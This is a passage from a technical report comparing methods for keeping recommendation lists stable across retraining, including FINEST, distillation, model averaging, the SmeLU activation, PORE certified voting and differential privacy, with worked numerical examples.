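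The language-model recommender of Yoo and colleagues provides better evidence that moderate stability can improve accuracy. They update a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, each time new reviews arrive. Their method, PESO, penalises the adapter for moving away from its previous state. With this penalty, NDCG over the first five products was 9% higher for musical instruments, 2% higher for films and television and 1% higher for books than with the same updates without it. Both versions learn from the same new data, a control that FINEST's comparison lacks. As the penalty's weight increased from zero, accuracy rose at first and then fell or levelled off. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how similar the recommendation lists were.

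### Choosing the settings

The penalty weight λ probably affects FINEST's accuracy in a similar way. At λ = 0, FINEST has no ranking penalty and its MRR is 0.1665. At λ = 1, its MRR is 0.1682. With a very large λ, the model would mostly reproduce the base model's lists, so its MRR should fall back towards 0.158. Stability should keep rising as λ grows, so the best value depends on how much accuracy the operator will give up for more stability after MRR peaks.

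The share of interactions that FINEST changes in each epoch also affects both stability and accuracy. Raising it from zero to 1% improved both, but above 1%, Oh and colleagues found a trade-off between them. The filler item is one possible cause. If FINEST changed 10% of LastFM's plays, nearly 7% of the plays in each epoch would be of the filler item, the least popular song.

Setting *K* below the recommended 100 adds less stability but might help accuracy. At *K* = 10, if the correct next song is in 30th place, it isn't part of any comparison and can rise freely. At *K* = 100, the ordering penalty limits its rise. A team that tries a smaller *K* should also fix the entry penalty, because its weakness matters more when *K* is small.

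One way to choose the settings is:

1. Hold back the interactions just before the test period as validation data.
2. Make a copy of the training log with the kind of changes the service expects, such as last month's deletions.
3. Train the base model for 50 more epochs with no perturbations and no penalty. This is the missing control.
4. Fine-tune with λ at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 on both logs, with three seeds. Take the reference lists from the same source that the service will use in practice.
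5. Record MRR on the validation data and the top-10 Jaccard between the two models in each pair.
6. Discard any setting that another one beats on both measures.
7. From the rest, choose the most stable setting whose MRR is within a limit fixed in advance, such as 1% below the best result, including the control's.
8. Keep that λ and try changing 0.3% and 3% of the interactions per epoch instead of 1%.
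9. Run the chosen setting once on the test data, with new seeds.

The limit can change which version is selected. Applying step 6 to the table of FINEST's versions leaves only two, full FINEST and the one without the entry penalty. A limit of 1% below the best MRR would rule out full FINEST, while 2% would select it. An operator who sets the limit after seeing the results can justify either version.

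The procedure takes 48 training runs, including the control on both logs. If each run took 6.6 hours, as FINEST did on MovieLens-10M, the procedure would take 13 days on the same machine, so a large service may have to tune on a sample of its users.

### When a list ought to change

RLS counts every change in a list as a loss of stability, even an improvement. If a user asks a shop to delete their alcohol purchases, that user's list should change, and a high similarity score would mean the deletion had failed.

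| Change to the log | Should this user's list change? | Should other users' lists change? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an accidental tap from a long history | Hardly | No |
| Correcting one of a new user's three plays | Yes | Hardly |
| Deleting purchases at a user's request | Yes, wherever they influenced it | Hardly |
| Removing a bot's fake plays of a song | It has no real user | Yes, wherever the bot pushed the song up |
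| Adding a month of new plays | Yes, if the user's taste has changed | Yes, if many users' tastes have changed |

Old reference lists are a particular problem after a deletion request. The base model generated them while the alcohol purchases were still in the log, so they may rank wine and beer near the top. Fine-tuning towards them would train the new model on information the user wanted deleted. The shop should at least discard that user's lists, though other users' lists may also reflect the deleted purchases. After removing a bot, the shop should rebuild the lists for everyone who saw the item the bot promoted.

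For new users, an operator could reduce the penalty gradually instead of switching it off below some minimum history. For example, it could multiply the penalty for each case by *n*/(*n* + 10), where *n* is the number of items in the history. A listener with two plays would then get 17% of the full penalty, and one with 50 would get 83%. This formula is an untested suggestion. Oh and colleagues leave open which other lists a service should not stabilise.

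FINEST still lets recommendations follow a user's changing tastes. If Ben switches from rock to jazz, his latest plays become part of the history that the model receives, so his list can change without retraining. But FINEST can prevent the model from learning a new pattern, for instance that people with Ben's history now tend to play song E next instead of song F.

### Measuring what a model takes up from new data

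Researchers call this ability to learn new patterns plasticity. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose a test for it. They took five-star book reviews by 1,488 Goodreads users and trained one model on data up to the end of 2013 and another on the 2014 data as well. To force a change, they gave half of the books in the 2014 data new identifiers, so that the models would treat them as unknown books. Then they tested both models on held-back reviews from each year, counting how often the right book was among the first 20:

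$$\text{stability} = 1-(S_{1,1}-S_{2,1}), \qquad \text{plasticity} = S_{2,2}-S_{1,2}$$

$S_{1,2}$ is the first model's hit rate on the second year, and so on. Stability falls below 1 if the newer model is worse than the older one at predicting the old year. Plasticity measures how much better the newer model is than the older one at predicting the new year.

| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
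|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (recommends what similar users chose) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| Matrix factorisation (learns a vector for each user and item) | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| NeuMF (a neural network) | 1.008 | 0.276 |

The nearest-neighbour method was the most stable and the least plastic, and matrix factorisation was the reverse. Lavoura and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a trade-off. But the differences in stability are small. Matrix factorisation lost 0.011, which amounts to about 16 of the 1,488 users. A stability score above 1 means the newer model was better even on the old year. The newer model had more training data, including reviews written after the ones it had to predict, which Lavoura and colleagues acknowledge may cause bias. The plasticity scores depend heavily on the relabelling, because the older model could not recommend a book whose identifier was not in its training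 data.

This kind of stability is very different from RLS because it depends on a hit rate. Like MRR, a hit rate can stay the same even when the lists change, or move when they hardly do. An operator who wants steady lists needs both scores, RLS for small edits and plasticity for new data.

### Users who lose from too much stability

The right balance may differ between users. *Continual Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Kang and Tong, 2025) lists balancing stability and plasticity for each user among the demands specific to recommendation. *Embracing Plasticity* (Yoo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Amazon reviews by comparing retraining a model on all the old and new data with continuing to train the old model on the new data only.

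For CDs and vinyl, training on only the new data, rather than retraining on everything, raised Recall@10 from 0.81% to 1.17% for the half of users whose tastes had shifted most, and from 0.97% to 1.07% for the other half. For video games, the gains were 0.44 and 0.26 percentage points. When Yoo and colleagues shuffled the reviews out of time order, retraining on everything did better, which suggests that the old data did harm because it was out of date.

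The comparison between the two groups is less certain. The gains varied a lot across the five seeds, and the gap between the groups for video games could be due to chance. The "shifted" group also consists of the users whose representations moved most during training on new data. These users would tend to show larger differences between the two methods whether or not their tastes had changed.

The same study introduces PISA, which keeps the embeddings of users with steady tastes close to their old values and moves those of users with shifting tastes towards the values that training on new data alone would give them. Compared with plain training on new data, PISA raised Recall@10 from 0.86% to 1.03% for CDs and from 1.38% to 1.57% for video games. A version of PISA that only adds stability did worse on video games than plain training on new data, so preserving old preferences can reduce accuracy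 even when the method selects which users' preferences to preserve.

New users can also lose out. In their language-model study, Yoo and colleagues compared customers who returned after a long absence with customers who appeared only in the latest data. A method that kept the previous adapter frozen and added a new one was 6% more accurate for returning customers than one that kept updating a single adapter, but 13% less accurate for new ones. PESO did better than both methods for both groups. Its mathematics suggests why. In a simplified version, for each independent direction in which the parameters can move,

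$$\text{new value} = \frac{a}{a+\lambda}\,(\text{best value for the new data}) + \frac{\lambda}{a+\lambda}\,(\text{old value})$$

where *a* is the strength of the evidence in the new data. With λ = 2, the parameters move 80% of the way to the new optimum if *a* is 8, and 20% if it is 0.5. Strong new patterns therefore get through, while weak ones change little. FINEST's ordering penalty is closer to all or nothing: in the derivation above, a true song in fifth place stays there if λ is above 0.82 and reaches first place if it is below 0.78.

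Oh and colleagues tested FINEST after a single round of training, so their accuracy results don't cover a service that keeps using old lists through many updates. An engineer could test this by fine-tuning a model on July's data towards June's lists, then comparing its accuracy on August's plays with that of an ordinarily retrained model. The comparison should separate new users, users whose tastes have shifted and everyone else, because a gain for a large group of steady users could hide a loss for the other two groups.

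## Other ways to steady a recommender, and what can be guaranteed

FINEST steadies a recommender by preserving the order of earlier lists. Other methods keep something else steady, such as the model's predictions or weights. Google has used several of these other methods in live products, but nearly all published evidence concerns single predictions, such as the chance that someone clicks an advertisement, rather than whole ranked lists.

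### Learning from the previous model

Churn is the share of cases in which a new model's prediction differs from the old one's. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, explain why a company would want less of it. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and its replacement 91%. If the replacement keeps every correct answer and fixes errors in 1% of cases, churn is 1% and every change is an improvement. If it gets 9% of cases newly wrong and 10% newly right, churn is 19%. To be confident of the improvement, staff would have to check about ten changed answers in the first scenario and almost 1,000 in the second.

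Their remedy is to train the new model partly on the old one's predictions. Where the old model was right, the training target is a mixture of its prediction and the true answer. Where it was wrong, the target is a scaled-down version of the true answer. They tried this with three learning methods on three datasets. Churn fell in all nine combinations, by 14% to 46%, and the new model's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

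The same paper contains an earlier version of FINEST's simulated perturbations. Before the first release, the researchers trained a chain of 30 models, each on a random 80% of the data and each anchored to the one before. This increased the average reduction in churn from 25% to 28%.

Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, use the mixture for every case, whether the old model was right or wrong. Training one model on another's predictions is known as distillation. For a recommender, the target would be

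$$a\cdot(\text{the item the user chose}) + (1-a)\cdot(\text{the old model's probabilities})$$

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. They proved that the most accurate model within a given limit on churn is a mixture of this kind, with the true probabilities in place of the single choice. Choosing *a* therefore amounts to choosing how much churn to allow.

To test the method, they trained a model on 1,000 examples, then retrained it on those and 1,000 new ones, and repeated this 100 times. For each method, they report the lowest churn it reached while staying at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, churn was 52.0% with ordinary retraining and 29.1% with distillation. Distillation had the lowest churn on all 24 datasets in the main comparison. When the old model had been trained on only 100 examples, distillation had the lowest churn in about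 half of the tests on simple networks.

Neither paper tested recommenders, but an example shows how distillation would affect the order of a list. Suppose the old model gives song F a probability of 0.12 and song E 0.10 for histories like Ben's. In the new log, these listeners play E next 20% of the time and F 10%. With *a* = 0.5, the targets are 0.15 for E and 0.11 for F, so E moves ahead. If they had played E only 11% of the time, the targets would be 0.105 for E and 0.11 for F, and F would stay ahead. FINEST's ordering penalty, at its recommended weight, could keep F ahead in both cases.

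However, distillation does little to protect near ties. If two neighbouring songs with probabilities of 0.031 and 0.030 swap, the distillation loss rises by about 0.00003 and FINEST's penalty by about 0.07. Distillation should therefore stop large movements in Ben's list but allow many small ones. This may be enough for a page where order hardly matters, but a team that needs the exact order would have to add a ranking penalty.

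### Starting from the last weights

An option that takes less computation is to start each retraining from the previous model's weights, known as a warm start. The new model begins with the old one's recommendation lists, which change only as far as further training changes the weights. FINEST also starts this way.

In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a warm start helped only a little, lowering churn on CIFAR-10 from 52.0% to 47.6%. On 9 of the 12 image datasets, the warm-started model was also less accurate than one trained from scratch. This was a harsh test, because the training data doubled between releases. A recommender whose log grows by 1% overnight would probably stay much closer to its old lists.

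*Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) gives two reasons why Google's engineers are wary of warm starts. If the previous model was poor, its successors inherit the problem. When engineers redesign the network, the old weights may no longer fit it. Distillation needs only the old model's predictions, so it avoids the second problem but not the first.

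Like old reference lists, the old weights and predictions also still reflect records that users have since asked the service to delete.

### Averaging several models

Shamir and Lin work on large models that predict whether people will click on advertisements, install apps or read content. To measure how much two training runs disagree, they divide the gap between the two predictions for each case by the average of the two, then average the results over all cases. If one model predicts a 4% chance of a click and the other 5%, the prediction difference for that case is 1/4.5, or 22%.

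In one Google advertising system, the predictions of two models with the same design and data differed by 17% on average. Starting both models from the same weights did not solve the problem, because Google spreads training over many machines, and small variations in their work can make two runs produce different models.

Averaging the predictions of several models cancels out part of this randomness. If the models' errors are independent, averaging three of them should divide the difference by √3, reducing it from 17% to 9.8%. Shamir and Lin measured 12%. The measured difference may be higher because engineers often shrink the models they average to save computing, and smaller models may vary more.

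*On the Factory Floor* (Anil and colleagues, 2022), also from Google, reports the same two figures and a refinement called anti-distillation. Anti-distillation adds a term to the loss that pushes the three models' predictions apart, so that each captures something different. This lowered the difference to 10% without reducing accuracy.

The main drawback of averaging several models is that it takes more computing resources. Three models need three sets of embeddings, and fetching them slows training. In Google's systems, an average of small models was also less accurate than one large model that used the same amount of computation. A company can avoid serving several models by distilling their average into one, but it still has to train and maintain the original models as teachers.

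These figures come from retraining on the same data. They should also hold after small edits to the data if deleting a few plays has much the same effect as changing the seed, but neither Google paper tests this.

Comparing several models can also help an operator foresee changes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) reports that the cases on which equally good models disagree often include most of the cases whose predictions change after a data update. A music service that has trained three models with different random seeds could therefore compare their lists before a release to find the listeners whose recommendations are most likely to change at the next one.

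### Smooth activation functions

An activation function is a formula that a neural network applies to the numbers passing through each layer. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and Shamir and Lin identify this jump as a major cause of differences between training runs.

Suppose a unit in the network receives +0.01 in one training run and −0.01 in another. With ReLU, the first run adjusts the weights behind that unit and the second leaves them alone, so a tiny difference sends the two runs different ways. Shamir and Lin replace the corner with a curve. Their function, SmeLU, is

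$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le-\beta\\[2pt] \dfrac{(x+\beta)^2}{4\beta} & -\beta\le x\le\beta\\[2pt] x & x\ge\beta\end{cases}$$

where β sets the width of the curve. At β = 1, the slopes at +0.01 and −0.01 are 0.505 and 0.495, so the two runs adjust the weights almost equally.

| Google advertising model | Prediction difference between two training runs |
|---|---|
| One model with ReLU | 17% |
| Average of three | 12% |
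| Average of three with anti-distillation | 10% |
| One model with SmeLU | 7.5% |

The last figure comes from Shamir and Lin, who found no loss of accuracy compared with averaging three models. *On the Factory Floor* gives "less than 10%" for SmeLU, with accuracy 0.1% higher, which is about the smallest gain that Google's team counts as significant. Serving one model instead of three also saves computing. In another system, dropping the averaging made training 33% faster.

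Widening SmeLU's curve makes training more repeatable but eventually makes the model less accurate, because it can no longer separate good recommendations from bad ones. The benefit also doesn't extend to runs that start from very different weights or shuffle the data too aggressively. Because the activation function shapes everything the network learns, a team would normally have to train a new model to use SmeLU.

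Lower prediction differences also don't guarantee stable lists. A 7.5% difference in a song's probability corresponds to a shift of about 0.075 in its score. The seven near-tied songs in the earlier example were 0.003 to 0.007 apart, so shifts of about 0.075 could easily reorder them if the shifts differed from song to song. In the one result close to a measure of list stability, SmeLU lowered the rate of swapped recommendations in a content recommender by a modest 6%.

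The models in the FINEST experiments also suggest that smoothness is not enough. BERT4Rec was more stable than TiSASRec before fine-tuning, which fits their original designs, where BERT4Rec uses a smooth activation and TiSASRec uses ReLU. But LSTM was the least stable of the three, even though its functions are all smooth.

### Why accuracy under noise is a different goal

Many papers claim "robust" recommendations, and some use the word "stability", but both terms usually mean that accuracy holds up when the data are noisy or under attack.

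One such approach, adversarial training, finds the small disturbance that harms the model most and trains the model to cope with it. Most of these methods for recommenders disturb the model's parameters, according to *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024). *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) measures both ordinary performance and robustness by the error in a user's recommendations. Adversarial training may not suit changes to the training data, even when the aim is to limit that error. Xu, Wu and Lian (2023), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, consider it a weak defence against poisoned logs because it mainly targets altered input. They instead fine-tune the model on similar training data just before it makes each recommendation.

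Denoising tries to limit the influence of misleading interactions. *RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats page views and abandoned shopping carts as unreliable evidence of what people will buy. Its method pulls what the model learns about a user from views closer to what it learns from purchases, and penalises the model for doing much better on one kind of behaviour than another. The paper reports "remarkable stability" under noise, meaning that recommendations stay accurate when false interactions are added.

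*Quality-Aware Collaborative Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* instead randomly deletes and inserts items in users' histories and trains a module to restore the originals, using other users' histories as a guide. The module then edits real histories, and the recommender learns from both the original and edited histories. The paper again measures success by how well the model predicts the next item.

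A model can pass such a test while its lists change completely, because next-item accuracy depends on the rank of only one item. Oh and colleagues make this objection to most earlier work on robust recommenders.

A denoiser can even add instability. Suppose it drops every play with a reliability score below 0.5, and one of Ana's plays scores 0.501 in one training run and 0.499 in the next. The play then appears in only one of the two cleaned logs, although nobody edited the data. Weighting plays by their reliability instead of dropping them would avoid this jump.

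### A guarantee from voting

FINEST's scores are averages over the changes that Oh and colleagues tried, so an untested change could do more damage. A certificate is a proof that covers every change up to a stated limit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the definition for classifiers: if a case is certified, no change within the limit can alter its prediction.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, extend the idea to recommendation lists. Their method guarantees that at least *r* of a user's recommended items will stay if an attacker adds up to *e* fake users, whatever ratings those users give. It works as follows:

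1. Draw a random group of users, for example 200 out of 943.
2. Train a small recommender on that group's ratings alone. For each user in the group, it casts one vote, for the item it ranks first.
3. Repeat this many times with new groups, 100,000 by default.
4. Show each user the ten items with the most votes.

A fake user can influence only the models whose groups include that user. All the other votes stay exactly as they were.

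For example, a service with nine listeners could make one model for every possible pair, or 36 models. Ben belongs to eight of the pairs. The models for those pairs give four votes to song A, three to B and one to C, so the service shows him A and B.

Each fake user forms one new pair with Ben, which adds one vote that the attacker controls. In the table, a tie counts as a loss.

| Fake users | The most harmful use of their votes | Songs certain to stay |
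|---|---|---|
| 1 | C rises to 2 votes, still behind B | 2 |
| 2 to 6 | C reaches at least 3 and can replace B | 1 |
| 7 | C and a new song D both reach 4 and can replace A and B | 0 |

To remove both songs, the attacker must raise two others to at least A's four votes. C needs three more votes and D needs four, so six fake users are not enough.

With 943 users, there are too many possible groups of 200 to train a model on each one. Jia and colleagues therefore draw groups at random and allow for sampling error, so that the chance that one or more users get a wrong guarantee is at most 0.1%. The guarantee applies to the vote of models trained on all possible groups, which the 100,000 sampled models only approximate.

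Smaller groups give a much stronger guarantee. With groups of 200 out of 943 users, one fake user adds new votes equal to 27% of Ben's genuine ones, and three fake users add about as many as he had. With groups of 50, one fake user would add only 5%. But a model trained on 50 people has less data about musical taste, so its recommendations can be worse.

### What the vote costs

Jia and colleagues compared the vote with a single ordinary model without an attack. They used two simple methods: item-based recommendation, which suggests items similar to those the user rated, and BPR, which trains a model to rank a user's rated items above unrated ones. Precision@10 is the share of the ten recommended items that are among the held-back items the user rated. Recall@10 is the share of those held-back items that appear in the ten recommendations.

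| Data | Method | Precision@10, one model → vote | Recall@10, one model → vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | Item-based | 0.331 → 0.333 | 0.176 → 0.178 |
| | BPR | 0.350 → 0.352 | 0.182 → 0.173 |
| MovieLens 1M | Item-based | 0.270 → 0.263 | 0.104 → 0.104 |
| | BPR | 0.324 → 0.363 | 0.118 → 0.119 |

The largest loss was just under 5%, in BPR's recall on the smaller dataset, and BPR's precision on the larger one rose by 12%. These results come from groups of 300 and 1,000 users, which are larger than the researchers' defaults of 200 and 500 for their guarantees. They found that accuracy without an attack was similar for different group sizes, but one fake user adds votes worth 46% of Ben's genuine ones with groups of 300, compared with 27% with groups of 200. An accuracy and a guarantee quoted together should therefore come from the same setting.

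The larger drawback is the amount of computing required. If each small model took a minute to train, 100,000 of them would take 69 days on one machine. The work can easily be split across machines, and on MovieLens-10M the researchers used only 1,000 models.

The guarantee covers which items stay in the recommendations but not their order, and it doesn't stop an attacker from promoting one chosen item. The proof works for any base method, but the experiments didn't include sequential recommenders.

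Most importantly for small edits, the guarantee covers new fake users, not changes to real ones. If Ana edited her history in the nine-listener example, only one of Ben's eight votes could change, because only one comes from a pair that includes her. But that vote could move from B to C, leaving them tied at two votes each, so one edited listener can do as much harm here as two fake ones. If Ben's own history changes, all eight votes can change and there is no guarantee. This analysis of edited histories follows from counting the votes and is not part of the paper.

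### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result of a computation. It also limits that person's influence on other people's recommendations. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates do and don't secure, lists differential privacy among the tools for building certificates.

A private training method usually caps how far each user's data can move the parameters and then adds random noise. The definition says that, for any outcome,

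$$\Pr[\text{outcome with Ana's data}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[\text{outcome without Ana's data}]$$

and the same with the two sides exchanged. A small ε means that Ana's data hardly affect the chances. Suppose song A has a 60% chance of being in Ben's top ten when Ana's data are in the log. The definition allows these chances when they are not:

| ε | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
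|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 64% |
| 1 | 22% | 85% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 99.99% |

At ε = 8, Ben learns practically nothing from the bound. The real effect of Ana's data may still be tiny, because the definition has to cover the most influential possible user. The bound also weakens quickly when several users' data change. If ε is 0.1 for one user, it is 10 for a change to 100 users' data.

A lower ε requires more noise, which tends to reduce accuracy. The noise can also make the lists less stable. Even if Ana's data had no effect, two models trained with independent noise would each have a 60% chance of recommending song A, so the song would be in one list and missing from the other 48% of the time. Differential privacy keeps the chances steady, which is a sensible aim for privacy, but the list Ben sees can still change.

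### Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability bounds the scores directly. In the form that Cormier and colleagues use, a training method is β-stable if replacing any one training example can never move any score by more than β. (This β has nothing to do with the one in SmeLU.)

A small β would guarantee the order of songs in a list unless their scores are close. If replacing one play can't move any score by more than β, two songs whose scores are more than 2β apart can't swap places. For *k* replaced plays, the scores have to be more than 2*k*β apart.

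Support vector machines and some other simple methods have this property, and their β shrinks as the training data grow. With suitably scaled data, β is roughly 1/(*cm*), where *m* is the number of training examples and *c* is the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model simple. LastFM has about 1.16 million training plays. At *c* = 1, replacing 0.1% of them could move a score by at most 0.001. Any two songs whose scores differ by more than 0.002 would therefore keep their order, which would protect even the seven near-tied songs.

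But regularisation that strong would usually squeeze the scores together and make the model less accurate. At *c* = 0.0001, the same formula allows a score to move by 10, the full range of scores in many lists. The bound is loose because it assumes every replaced play does the most harm possible and all the effects add up. In practice, most of the effects partly cancel out.

Neural recommenders generally don't have a useful bound of this kind, because small differences can lead their training to different solutions. An operator who needs such a bound could use a simpler model, such as a regularised regression, and check how much accuracy it loses.

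### Newer certificates

Recent work aims to produce certificates with less computation and to extend them to more models. Randomised smoothing, one of the most general methods, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and certifies the most common answer. Such a certificate could protect Ana's recommendations from errors in the history given to the model, but it could not protect Ben's when the model is retrained on changed data.

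*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes less demanding alternatives for classifiers that give a weaker, marginal guarantee, which holds for most cases on average instead of for each one. If a music service had a 95% marginal guarantee for its lists, about 50 of every 1,000 lists could violate it, and they might all belong to the listeners whose recommendations are already the least accurate.

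*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) addresses both poisoned training data and altered inputs. Certificates against poisoning are closer to what a recommender needs, but a proof about one prediction would have to be extended to cover the order of a whole list.

### Choosing a method

Several of these methods work together. For example, a team could train a model with a smooth activation function and distil the previous release into it.

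| Situation | Method to try | What it keeps steady | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order of the list must survive retraining | FINEST with stored lists | The order of the top items | Fine-tuning after each retraining, and old patterns may persist | Tests on small public datasets |
| Lists should follow strong new patterns but not weak ones | Distillation from the previous model | The old model's probabilities | One more setting to tune, and weak protection for near ties | Strong for classifiers, none for ranked lists |
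| The log changes little and computing is scarce | Warm start | The starting weights | Inherits a poor model's faults | Small gains for classifiers |
| Lists change even when the data don't, and computing is plentiful | Average of several models | The average prediction | Several models to train, and usually to serve | Google's live advertising systems |
| The same problem, but the service can run only one model | Smooth activation | The course of training | A new model trained from scratch | Google's live systems, with a 6% drop in swapped recommendations in one |
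| Noisy clicks make recommendations less accurate | Denoising | Next-item accuracy | An extra module or training goal | Accuracy tests, which don't measure lists |
| Attackers can open fake accounts and the operator needs proof | PORE | A minimum number of recommended items | Up to 100,000 small models | A proof, and tests on film ratings |
| The service must limit what its model reveals about each user | Differential privacy | The chance of each outcome | Added noise, which can unsettle lists | A proof, often too loose to say much about lists |
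| The operator needs a bound and can accept a simple model | Regularised regression or similar | Every score, within a fixed limit | Possibly lower accuracy | A proof, useful only with strong regularisation |
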